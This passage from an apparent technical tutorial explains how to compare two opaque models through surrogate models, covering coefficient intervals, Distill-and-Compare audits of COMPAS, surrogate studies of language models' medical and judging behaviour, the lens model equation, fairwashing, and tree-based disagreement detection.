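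The covariance term is needed because both surrogates are fitted to the same applicants. A few unusual applicants in the sample may raise both income coefficients, and most of that shared error cancels when one coefficient is subtracted from the other. Suppose both coefficients have a standard error of 0.10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.01 - 0.016} \approx 0.063$. For an estimated difference of 0.20, the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.32. Without the covariance, it would run from −0.08 to 0.48, and the bank would wrongly conclude that the difference might be zero.

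For the same reason, the bank should not rely on checking whether the separate intervals for A and B overlap. They can overlap even when the difference is clearly not zero. With least squares, the simplest correct method is to regress the difference in scores on the features, because the standard errors from that regression account for the covariance. For other surrogates, the bank can resample its applicants many times, refit both surrogates on each resample and see how much the difference between their coefficients varies.

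If the bank can query both models freely, it can make these intervals as narrow as it likes by adding applicants. A narrow interval means only that the bank has estimated the best-fitting coefficient precisely, and the surrogate may still have the wrong shape.

### Distill-and-Compare

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) developed the best-known version of this method for auditors who cannot query the model they are studying. The auditor has only a dataset with each person's risk score, later outcome, and some or all of the features behind the score. Tan and colleagues fit an additive surrogate to the scores by least squares, then fit a second additive model to the real outcomes, using the same features and people. Subtracting the second model's curves from the first's shows where the score assigns more or less risk than the outcomes suggest.

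This method compares a black-box score with a readable model of real outcomes to find possible errors in the score, whereas the bank wants to find differences between two opaque models. The least-squares result above does not apply here because the outcome model is fitted to yes-or-no events with a logistic curve. Each set of curves is also a separate approximation, so the difference between them combines the errors of both. To compare A with B, the bank would replace the outcome model with a second surrogate.

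Tan and colleagues first had to put scores and outcomes on one scale, so that each score had a straight-line relationship with the log-odds of the outcome. The COMPAS reoffending score and a score for police stops in New York already had one, but a Chicago police score did not. Risk hardly changed for Chicago scores below 350 and then rose sharply. This might be because the score's makers stretched the more important part of the scale, or because the people in the dataset differed from those in the original training data. For the Chicago score and a loan score, they therefore learned a curve that converted scores to the right scale, and fitted the surrogate to the converted scores. This calibration makes the subtraction meaningful, but it also hides some errors. For example, if a score overstated everybody's risk by half, the conversion would remove that error before the comparison.

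Tan and colleagues calculated the intervals by splitting the data many times into training and test parts, fitting both models on each split, and computing the variances and covariance of the curves across splits. The intervals tend to be too wide, which they preferred because it reduces false alarms. Each interval applies to one point on a curve, such as age 50, not to the whole curve.

**Tests with partly known answers.** The New York score was a published formula for estimating the chance that a person stopped by police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. With 126,457 stops and 40 features, the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature 0. This confirms that the procedure works, but the test was easy because the score was a short sum.

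The Chicago score was a harder case because its formula was not public. It estimated a person's chance of being involved in a shooting, as offender or victim. The police had released 16 features and said that the score used only eight of them. Tan and colleagues gave the surrogate all 16, and it assigned importance only to the eight that the police said they used. The others included race and sex. The outcome model did find useful information in the unused features, so their lack of importance in the surrogate does not mean that they are unrelated to shootings.

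**The COMPAS audit.** The surrogate of COMPAS and the outcome model had very similar curves for the number of prior offences. They differed on other features:

- COMPAS gave low risk to people aged 18 and 19, whose actual risk appeared to be the highest of any age.
- It gave Black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcomes suggested.
- It gave women more risk than the outcomes suggested, and men less.

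Some of these groups were small, as only 3% of people were aged 18 to 20 and 19% were women. The recorded outcomes may also reflect past discrimination, so a score that matched them would not necessarily be fair. For the youngest group, Tan and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may handle interactions badly. In the outcome data, the effect of being very young depended strongly on sex, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay in custody. A model that could not represent this might compensate by lowering the risk scores of all young people.

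The larger problem is that the surrogate did not match COMPAS well. The table shows the root-mean-square error of four kinds of surrogate, in each score's own units.

| Score and its range | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Loan grade (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police (0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
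| New York stops (0–5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

An error of 2 on a 10-point scale is large, and a more flexible surrogate did not reduce it. Adding about 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only to 1.98, and training on just 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. The most likely explanation is that COMPAS uses information that ProPublica's data lacks.

Tan and colleagues designed a test for whether a score depends on a feature missing from the data. If it does, and the feature also helps to predict outcomes, both the surrogate and the outcome model will make larger errors for people on whom the feature has a strong effect. The sizes of the two models' errors should therefore be positively correlated. The 95% interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, while for the other three scores it included zero or came very close to it. The test cannot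 detect a missing feature that has no bearing on outcomes. It could also give a false positive if both models made larger errors for the same people for some other reason, such as a relationship whose shape neither could represent. The random forest's equally poor fit to COMPAS makes that explanation less likely here.

The missing information also weakens the finding about race, because an unrecorded feature's effect may appear in the surrogate as an effect of race. Rudin's objection to ProPublica's regression therefore applies here too.

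**Loans before and after the financial crisis.** The loan score came from Lending Club, an online lender. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. This pattern was much weaker in the surrogate of Lending Club's score, and Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have updated its model cautiously and with a delay. They were not looking for this difference. An auditor who compares all the curves does not need to decide in advance which features are suspicious. For this reason, Tan and colleagues include protected features such as race even when the lender says that its model ignores them.

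### Three language models estimating medical risks

Researchers can create far better data when they can query the models freely. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear surrogates to the language models GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models date from 2023 or 2024 and have long since been replaced, so the results are useful mainly as an example of the method.

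Han and colleagues invented 20,000 patients, each with values for 20 risk factors for heart disease and stroke. They described each patient in a sentence and asked every model for the patient's ten-year risk as a percentage, ten times over. They then fitted one linear regression per model. These are some of the coefficients, in percentage points of risk:

| Feature | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
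|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 14.56 | 8.34 | 4.90 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 12.36 | 4.96 | 5.34 |
| Current smoker | 5.42 | 6.06 | 2.56 |
| Waist-hip ratio, per 1.0 | 0.43 | 3.95 | −0.31 |
| Uric acid, per mg/dL | 0.035 | 0.053 | −0.046 |

Han and colleagues point out that the coefficient for waist-hip ratio was 9.3 times as large for Claude as for GPT-4. For Gemini it was slightly negative, although a higher ratio is an established risk factor. They also note that Gemini's coefficient for uric acid had the opposite sign to those of the other two models.

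The differences for waist-hip ratio and uric acid are tiny in practice. The waist-hip coefficient describes the effect of a 1.0 change in the ratio, which is far more than patients differ by. Among the UK volunteers whom Han and colleagues used for a later test, the middle half had ratios between 0.80 and 0.93. Moving from the bottom to the top of that range changes Claude's estimate by about 0.5 percentage points, GPT-4's by 0.06 and Gemini's by −0.04. Across the middle half of uric acid values, the changes in Claude's and Gemini's estimates differ by less than 0.2 points. But a diagnosis of diabetes raises GPT-4's estimate by almost 10 points more than Gemini's. That difference matters more to patients, although all three models give higher estimates for people with diabetes.

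The models' coefficients for race differed widely in a second experiment, on kidney function. Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product. An equation from 2009 also raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients. This adjustment can delay the diagnosis of kidney disease, and medical societies have since abandoned it. Han and colleagues fitted the logarithm of each language model's estimate, so that a difference between coefficients corresponds to a ratio between estimates. With other features equal, GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for white patients, Claude's were 22.7% higher and Gemini's were 0.8% higher. If Claude estimated 55 for a white patient, it would estimate about 67 for a comparable Black patient, above the common threshold of 60 for diagnosing chronic kidney disease.

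The models ranked differently by racial adjustment depending on the task. For men's lung capacity, GPT-4's estimates were 0.01 litres lower for Black patients, compared with 0.24 litres for Gemini and 0.44 for Claude. A comparison of coefficients for one question may therefore be a poor guide to how the same models differ on another.

Han and colleagues report the surrogates' fidelity, measured by R-squared, only as a range across the three models, from 0.683 to 0.876 for heart disease and from 0.840 to 0.957 for kidney function. Separate figures for GPT-4 are above 0.81 for heart disease, so the lowest value belongs to Claude or Gemini, but readers cannot tell which. At an R-squared of 0.683, the surrogate's typical error is 56% of the standard deviation of the model's answers. Some of that error may come from random variation between repeated answers, and some may come from logic that a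 linear formula cannot express.

Han and colleagues also tested the surrogates on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank health study. All three surrogates ranked people by risk slightly better than two standard medical risk calculators did. This test measured accuracy rather than fidelity to the language models, because it compared the surrogates' predictions with real heart attacks and strokes. Han and colleagues also consider it an advantage that the surrogates' predictions vary smoothly, whereas the language models' answers cluster around certain values. But if the surrogates are meant to describe the language models, failing to reproduce those clusters is an error.

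**Intervals.** Han and colleagues give an interval for each coefficient but none for the differences between models. They also entered the ten answers about each patient as separate data points. These answers are probably nearly identical, because the researchers set the models' randomness to its minimum, and if so they contain little more information than one answer. If they were fully identical, the correct intervals would be $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as wide, and GPT-4's interval for waist-hip ratio and Gemini's for uric acid would include zero. The differences for diabetes and race are much too large for this to matter. Since all three models assessed the same patients, anyone with the published data could average each model's answers for each patient, regress the difference between two models on the features, and get the right interval for each difference in coefficients.

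Han and colleagues drew every feature independently, so an invented patient's race had no connection with their age or creatinine level. The coefficient of race therefore cannot pick up the effect of another feature. With independent features, the coefficient of a yes-or-no feature estimates the average change in the model's answer when only that feature changes, even if the model is not linear. This makes the evidence that Claude's kidney estimates depended on race much stronger than ProPublica's evidence about COMPAS.

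The average, however, is over invented patients who may not resemble real ones. About half of them had diabetes and half had chronic kidney disease, compared with 4.5% and 1.0% in UK Biobank. Han and colleagues reason that these proportions should not affect the coefficients in a large enough sample, but that is true only if the features don't interact. Suppose model A adds 5 points for diabetes in patients with healthy kidneys and 15 points in patients with kidney disease, while model B always adds 8. In the invented sample, A's coefficient for diabetes is 10, which is 2 more than B's. In a population where 1% have kidney disease, A's coefficient is 5.1, which is 2.9 less than B's. Comparing coefficients from the invented sample would therefore misidentify which model adds more points for diabetes on average in real patients.

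Han and colleagues had reasons to avoid real records, including privacy and the risk that a language model had seen the records in training and would remember the outcomes. A reasonable compromise is to fit the surrogates twice, once to patients with independent features and once to invented patients with realistic combinations of features, and to be suspicious of any difference between the two models' coefficients that changes sign from one fit to the other.

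### Comparing the judgements of language models and people

Regression can also compare judgements about text, if researchers first turn the text into features. Developers often use language models as judges, asking which of two responses to a question is better. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 such judges about 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge chose the better response and said which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression for each judge to predict its overall choices from the attributes.

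Each judge rated the attributes itself, so the regressions initially had different inputs. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for 19 of the judges with a common set of ratings, based on the majority view. They also divided each judge's weights by their average size, which removes the scale problem of logistic coefficients. The judges still had different priorities. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. With the common ratings, the regressions predicted 82.0% of the judges' choices on held-out data, about the same as with each judge's own ratings.

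To test whether the differences could be noise, Cao and colleagues simulated 19 judges with identical true weights and fitted the same regressions to their choices. The fitted weights had an average correlation of 0.94 between simulated judges, compared with 0.61 between the real judges, so estimation error explains only a small part of the variation. This check is useful for any comparison of coefficients because it shows how much two surrogates would differ if the models were the same.

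Large differences in weights can have small effects on predictions. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's weights with those of a single judge, Qwen3.5-27B, prediction accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. Correlated attributes, such as detail and depth, probably explain much of this, because a regression can shift weight between them without changing many predictions. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) warns of the same problem in its regressions of language models' preferences among names and numbers, and checks the coefficients with pairs of items that differ in only one feature.

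The second "model" in a comparison can also be a group of people. Sociologists have long run factorial surveys, in which people rate invented cases whose details vary systematically, and used regression to estimate how much each detail affects the ratings. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave four such surveys to about 500 people each and to eleven open-weight language models, and fitted the same least-squares regression to every set of answers. Unlike Han and colleagues, they allowed for repeated answers in their standard errors, grouping answers by person for humans and by case for models.

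In a survey in Germany about how close a relationship people would accept with a described person, human respondents rated Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries lower. Some models had the opposite coefficients, for example rating Syrians above Poles. Some also rated men up to 0.26 points lower than women on a seven-point scale, while the difference among human respondents was not statistically significant. Weeber and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are free of prejudice, because negative biases persisted in tests that mentioned social groups less directly. They think an explicit mention triggers the socially desirable answers that models learn in training. The coefficients correctly describe how the models respond to a stated religion or nationality, but they may not hold when a name or a way of speaking only hints at it.

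Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimated the gap between people and six language-model judges directly, instead of subtracting two surrogates. They predicted each human rating from the judge's score and features of the text, so each feature's coefficient measures how much more or less people valued it than the judge did. In two datasets, all six judges valued length less than people did. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, the judges also valued creativity less and bold text more. A judge that values length less than people do may still prefer long responses. If a developer removed that preference altogether, the judge would move further from human opinion.

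The size of these gaps is harder to compare across judges. In the Chatbot Arena data, the length coefficient was −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano and −0.54 for GPT-4.1, but each is in units of that judge's own score, so the numbers don't show that the smaller model is four times as far from human opinion. Maia Polo and colleagues also describe their coefficients as associations, not causes, because they did not change the texts to see how the ratings responded.

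Similar coefficients don't guarantee similar decisions either. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) compares language models with people who chose between profiles made up of several attributes. The models matched people's choices fairly well on each attribute separately, but they did not consistently match the combinations of attributes people chose or individual people's choices.

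How useful a coefficient is also depends on how well its regression fits, and the fit can vary widely within one study. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked four language models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between options described by four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each model, setting and topic, and these regressions predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems overall. Accuracy was 89% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on policy questions but 65% for the reasoning version of Ministral-3-14B on software questions, where a coin toss would score 50%. Subtracting one of these two sets of coefficients from the other would compare a good description of one model with a poor description of the other.

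For some tasks, a model may have no adequate surrogate. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) tried 252 configurations of standard machine learning methods as surrogates for a language model that made predictions from tables of data. When the tables had many features, the best configuration agreed with the language model in only 64.8% of cases.

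## Why two accurate surrogates can miss the difference

Comparing surrogates for A and B may not show how the models differ, even if both surrogates are faithful. Fidelity measures how well a surrogate matches its own model over all applicants, but the bank cares about the smaller group on whom A and B differ. A surrogate that matches its model for nearly all applicants can still be wrong about many of the people in that group.

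### How the errors add up

Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the error rates of two surrogates for yes-or-no decisions, meaning one minus their fidelity. The bank predicts that A and B disagree about an applicant whenever their surrogates do. If both surrogates match their targets on that applicant, the prediction must be correct. A wrong prediction therefore requires at least one surrogate to be wrong, so

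$$P(\text{wrong prediction about disagreement}) \le e_A + e_B.$$

This holds for any number of classes. With only two classes, when both surrogates are wrong about an applicant, the prediction of whether the models agree is still correct because both answers flip. The exact error in the two-class case is therefore $e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}$, where $e_{AB}$ is the share of applicants on whom both surrogates are wrong.

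Suppose two models disagree about 100 of 1,000 applicants, and each has a surrogate with 95% fidelity. Comparing the surrogates could wrongly predict whether the models agree for up to 5% + 5% = 10% of applicants. The bank could match that worst-case error rate without surrogates by always predicting agreement, which would be wrong only about the 100 disputed applicants.

In the worst case, a surrogate gives the agreed answer for the 900 undisputed applicants, A's answer for 50 of the disputed ones and B's answer for the other 50. It has 95% fidelity to both models, but if the bank uses it for both, the bank will find no differences. If instead A's surrogate is wrong about 50 undisputed applicants and B's is wrong about a different 50, the surrogates disagree about 200 people, only half of whom are really in dispute. Even if the two surrogates' errors are independent, the bank will be wrong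 about whether the models disagree for about 95 applicants, only slightly fewer than the 100 in each of the other cases.

To be sure of doing better than always predicting agreement, the bank needs $e_A + e_B$ to be smaller than the disagreement rate, so models that disagree less often need more faithful surrogates. If two models disagree about 20% of applicants, two equally faithful surrogates each need fidelity above 90%. The small trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted from neural networks had fidelities between 85.7% and 95.9%, so there would be no guarantee for many pairs of such trees.

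### A difference hidden in the residuals

With scores, the error in the predicted difference is the difference between the two residuals:

$$(f - g) - (s_A - s_B) = r_A - r_B.$$

The residuals cancel if A and B depart from their surrogates in the same way, and add up if they depart in opposite ways.

Here is an extreme case. Code income as +1 for high and −1 for low, and job as +1 for settled and −1 for new, with equal numbers of applicants in the four groups. The two models' scores, in log-odds, are

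$$f = 3\,\text{income} + \text{income} \times \text{job}, \qquad g = 3\,\text{income} - \text{income} \times \text{job}.$$

| Applicant | Score from A | Score from B | Either surrogate | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, settled job | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| High income, new job | 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Low income, settled job | −4 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Low income, new job | −2 | −4 | −3 | 2 |

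The product of income and job averages zero at each income level and for each kind of job, so a linear surrogate leaves it out. Both surrogates are $3\,\text{income}$, with a coefficient of zero for job. The linear part has a variance of 9 and the product has a variance of 1, so each surrogate has an R-squared of 0.9. The two models each have a variance of 10, and their covariance is $9 - 1 = 8$, so their correlation is 0.8.

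Model A raises the scores of high earners with a settled job and lowers the scores of low earners with one, and model B does the reverse. Their scores differ by 2 points for every applicant, which is 63% of the standard deviation of either model's scores. The surrogates reproduce none of this difference, so the bank would conclude from them that both models don't use job history and are probably the same.

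How much the difference affects decisions depends on the approval threshold. If the bank approves everyone with a score above 0, the models never disagree. If it approves only applicants with scores above 3, which means a repayment probability above about 95%, A accepts high earners with settled jobs and B accepts high earners with new ones, so the models disagree on half of all applicants.

Exactly opposite residuals are unlikely in practice, but surrogates can miss a difference even when the residuals aren't opposite. When two models have the same linear part, they differ only in their residuals. If the residuals in this example were unrelated instead of opposite, the models would correlate at 0.9, and their surrogates would still be identical.

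### The lens model equation

Psychologists have a formula for how much of the agreement between two judges comes from their linear surrogates and how much from the residuals. Researchers usually credit its standard form to Tucker (1964), in *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch*. The formula grew out of Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person uses imperfect cues to judge something they cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early application from 1955, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' IQ test scores was 0.47.

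To derive it, write each model's score as its least-squares surrogate plus a residual, $f = s_A + r_A$ and $g = s_B + r_B$, with both surrogates fitted to the same applicants and features. The covariance of the scores has four parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,g) = \mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B) + \mathrm{Cov}(s_A,r_B) + \mathrm{Cov}(r_A,s_B) + \mathrm{Cov}(r_A,r_B).$$

Least squares leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every feature in the regression. Each surrogate is a weighted sum of those features, so it is uncorrelated with the other model's residual, and the two middle terms are zero.

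Now let $R_A$ be the correlation between A's scores and its surrogate, which is the square root of R-squared on the fitted sample. The surrogate's standard deviation is $R_A$ times that of A's scores, and the residual's is $\sqrt{1-R_A^2}$ times that of A's scores. The same holds for B. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of $f$ and $g$ gives the lens model equation:

$$\rho_{fg} = G\,R_A R_B + C\sqrt{1-R_A^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_B^2},$$

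where $G$ is the correlation between the two surrogates and $C$ is the correlation between the two residuals.

In the example above, $R_A^2 = R_B^2 = 0.9$, $G = 1$ and $C = -1$, so

$$\rho_{fg} = 1 \times 0.9 + (-1) \times 0.1 = 0.8.$$

If $C$ were 1 instead, the correlation would also be 1, and A and B would be the same model. The bank would see the same two surrogates in both cases, so it could tell the cases apart only by looking at the residuals.

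In the earlier example, the bank can see most of the difference between the models from their surrogates, which have income and job coefficients of 3 and 1 for A, and 2 and 3 for B. A was exactly linear, so $R_A = 1$ and the second term is zero. The surrogates correlate at $G = 0.79$, and with $R_B = 0.96$ this gives a correlation of 0.76 between the models. Most of the gap between 0.76 and 1 comes from the different coefficients.

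Most lens model studies use the equation to compare a person's judgments with actual outcomes and explain how accurate the person is. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) reviews research that applied it to disagreements between people. In that case, $G$ measures how similar two people's policies are, and $R$ measures how consistently each person applies their own. If two people had identical policies, each with an $R$ of 0.8, and their residuals were unrelated, their judgments would correlate at only 0.64. Dhami and Olsson call this "false disagreement" because the two people agree in principle but not in practice. In some experiments, people who worked together came to share a policy but applied it less and less consistently, so they continued to disagree about as much as before.

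Most machine learning models always give the same output for the same input, so a low $R$ means that the model uses features missing from the surrogate or combines features in ways that the surrogate can't express. The residual is then part of the model's logic rather than inconsistency. If a language model varies its answers, its residual contains both logic and noise, and the bank would have to repeat questions to separate them.

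For the same reason, the bank should not copy psychologists' habit of ignoring the second term. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, analysed 259 judgement tasks and found an average $C$ of only 0.05, although they assumed a value of zero for many experiments that did not report one. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average of 0.08 and leave $C$ out of their analysis. But these studies compared people's judgements with real outcomes, and much of what a linear formula misses in either is noise. Two models trained on the same data may well have learned the same curves and interactions, which would make $C$ large. Karelaia and Hogarth found a higher average, 0.13, in tasks where people had to identify the cues themselves, and suggest that these people used information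 the researchers had not recorded.

The equation has other limits. It is based on correlations, so it ignores differences in averages, as Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) point out. If B scored every applicant one point lower than A, the correlation would be 1, yet B would reject more people. The equation has just two terms only when the surrogates are fitted by least squares. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* used logistic regression to model nurses' yes-or-no judgements, and its version of the equation needed two more terms for correlations between one side's predictions and the other side's residuals. Both surrogates must also use the same features, although *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* (Stewart, 1976) extended the analysis to judges with different cues.

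### Different surrogates, different stories

The linear surrogates in the example failed because a linear formula cannot represent a product. An additive surrogate with a term for the product of income and job would reproduce both models exactly, with a coefficient of +1 for A and −1 for B. A tree with four leaves would also work. The choice of surrogate class therefore determines which differences the bank can find.

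The type of model used as a surrogate may also affect which features appear important, even when two surrogates make the same predictions. No study has measured this directly for surrogates of a pair of models, but one has compared explanations of the models themselves. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. For test cases on which all five predicted the same class, the study used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, to compare how each pair of models ranked the features. The average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all 93,510 comparisons.

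On census data about income, the tree-based model XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. For 199 of 200 people who received the same prediction from both models, at least one of the top three features differed. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore flag one model and not the other.

Thackshanaramana concludes that model class causes these differences, citing a second experiment on 20 datasets. With identical training data, XGBoost and logistic regression had an average rank correlation of 0.369, while two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of 1. That baseline is weak, because a perfect correlation suggests that changing the seed produced the same model twice. The comparison between different tree-based algorithms is fairer and shows a smaller gap.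 Model class also doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since pairs of neural networks had correlations below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, not far below the 40.1% for linear models paired with trees.

The analogy with surrogates is also limited because the five models were different from one another. On average, all five predicted the same class for only 68.3% of the test cases, so some of the differences in ranking were real. Two surrogates of one target are supposed to describe the same thing, so if they rank its features differently, at least one ranking may reflect the surrogate rather than the target.

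Even within one class, equally faithful surrogates can differ. In the earlier example about job history, the formula "years in job, minus one if over 40" matched A perfectly on the sample, although A ignored age. Suppose B is an exact copy of A, but the bank's software returns the correct rule for A and the misleading formula for B. The bank would then wrongly report that B penalises older applicants and A doesn't. Ordinary least squares with the same features avoids this because it gives identical models identical surrogates, but tree algorithms and rule searches that break ties at random can give them different ones.

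### Choosing a flattering surrogate

A company that can choose among many faithful surrogates can pick one that makes its model look good. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values.

Suppose A approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. A surrogate that matches A except that it approves 50 more women has 95% fidelity but shows no gap. As with the disputed applicants, a few errors concentrated in one group can hide the pattern the auditor is looking for.

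Aïvodji and colleagues automated the search. Their algorithm looks for rule lists with a low total penalty for disagreement with the target, length, and unfairness. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. They ran the algorithm with 12 settings on each of two datasets and collected 50 rule lists per setting. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the target, then chose the most faithful of these.

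| Dataset | Unfairness of target | Unfairness of surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (men and women) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica reoffending data (Black and white defendants) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

In the census data, sex was the second most important feature in the target, a random forest, but the least important in the surrogate. The deception was less convincing on the reoffending data because the surrogate was wrong about a quarter of people, which should make an auditor suspicious.

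A larger study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), tested four kinds of target model and four measures of fairness, and found higher fidelities. Logistic surrogates less than half as unfair as their targets had fidelities above 92% on census income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on the reoffending data and 90% on credit card defaults. Some of these results were easy to achieve. The credit card models had gaps of only 2 or 3 percentage points in positive predictions to begin with, so halving them hid little. Fidelity was also measured simply as the share of cases where the surrogate and target agreed. If the target gives one answer much more often than the other, a surrogate that gives everybody that answer has high fidelity and also appears perfectly fair.

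The surrogates' fidelity and apparent fairness stayed about the same on new people, so testing them this way did not reveal that they were misleading. In the same study, one surrogate, fitted to a neural network trained on the census data, matched that network on 95% of people. It also matched an AdaBoost classifier on 94%, a random forest on 95% and an XGBoost model on 93%. If the bank accepted 93% fidelity, it could use this one surrogate for all four models and conclude that they did not differ.

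### Checks before trusting a comparison

The most direct check is to measure fidelity separately on the held-out applicants about whom A and B disagree. In the first example in this section, the shared surrogate had 95% fidelity to each model overall but only 50% on the disputed applicants. When the decision is yes or no, a surrogate that is right about A on a disputed case must be wrong about B, so if the two surrogates are the same, their fidelities on these cases add up to 100%. A useful pair should do much better, with both surrogates right about most disputed applicants. The bank should also count how often the surrogates disagree about undisputed applicants, since these disagreements are false alarms. Models that predict disagreement directly can make the same two kinds of error, which are measured by recall and precision.

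With scores, the equivalent is an R-squared for the difference:

$$R^2_{\text{diff}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (r_{A,i} - r_{B,i})^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}, \qquad d_i = f(x_i) - g(x_i).$$

In the residual example it is 0, although each surrogate has an R-squared of 0.9. The bank can also calculate $C$ and plot $r_A - r_B$ against each feature and each pair of features. In that example, a table by income and job would show the whole pattern, none of which would appear in a plot against either feature alone.

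Leftover differences often cluster in certain kinds of input. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, trained small language models to imitate larger ones, which raised the average similarity of their answers from 0.788 to 0.862 in one family of models. A language model acting as judge could still pick out the original's answer about 58% of the time in that family, where guessing would give 50%. The remaining differences were most visible in prompts about style and format, reworded or otherwise altered prompts, and technical questions. These imitations were not readable surrogates, but they also show that high average similarity can hide differences on particular kinds of input.

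Residuals can also help to detect fairwashing. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that a manipulated surrogate may have low fidelity for particular subgroups, though they did not test this. In the example with 50 extra approvals, fidelity is 100% for men and 90% for women. A more careful company could build a surrogate that approves 25 more women and 25 fewer men, which also closes the gap but gives 95% fidelity for both sexes. An auditor should therefore check the direction of the errors, which here are all extra approvals for women and extra rejections for men. For scores, an ordinary least-squares surrogate with a term for sex offers some protection, because its residuals average zero for each sex on the fitted data, so it must reproduce any gap in average scores there.

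Refitting both surrogates on resampled applicants shows whether a reported difference depends on a few people or on how an algorithm broke a tie. It will not reveal a problem with the surrogate class. In the residual example, large resamples would produce nearly identical surrogates for A and B every time, and the bank might take this stability as confirmation. To guard against a deliberately chosen surrogate, the auditor can search for the range of answers among all sufficiently faithful surrogates, as Aïvodji and colleagues did for unfairness. They found a wider range on the census data than on the reoffending data, so a single surrogate's fairness is weaker evidence on the census data. The bank could do the same for the effect of age in each model, and report a difference only if the two ranges don't overlap.

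Finally, the bank can fit a second class of surrogate, preferably one that can represent something the first can't. In the residual example, moving from a linear surrogate to an additive one without pair terms would not help, but a small tree might. If the two surrogates show conflicting effects for a feature, the bank can change that feature and query both models again. Changing a high earner's job from new to settled raises A's score by 2 and lowers B's by 2. The effects are reversed for a low earner, and the changes would average to zero over all applicants for both models, so the bank has to look at them separately by income.

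## Trees and rules that locate the disagreements

Comparing coefficients tells the bank how A and B differ on average in their use of each feature, but not which applicants they disagree about. Decision trees are better suited to that job, because each path through a tree describes a group of applicants. A difference model predicts, for each input, whether two target models will disagree. The bank can build one from trees in three ways, which Haldar and colleagues compare:

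- With separate trees, the bank fits one surrogate tree to A and another to B, and predicts a disagreement wherever the trees give different answers.
- With a direct tree, the bank labels every applicant "agree" or "disagree" and fits a single tree to those labels.
- With a joint tree, the bank fits both surrogates at once and makes them share their splits for as long as possible.

The bank can find where two separate trees disagree by laying one over the other. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, such as everyone aged 25 to 40 with an income below $30,000. The overlap between a leaf of one tree and a leaf of the other is also a box, and each tree gives a single answer throughout it. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), which is mainly about how models perform when the data change, uses this to prove that the region where two trees disagree is a union of separate boxes. The bank can therefore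 write the region as a list of rules, but the list may be very long. Two trees with six levels of splits have up to 64 leaves each, which makes up to 4,096 pairs of leaves to check.

### Precision and recall on disagreements

Let $T$ be the held-out applicants about whom A and B really disagree, and $F$ the applicants whom the difference model flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T \cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap F|}{|T|}.$$

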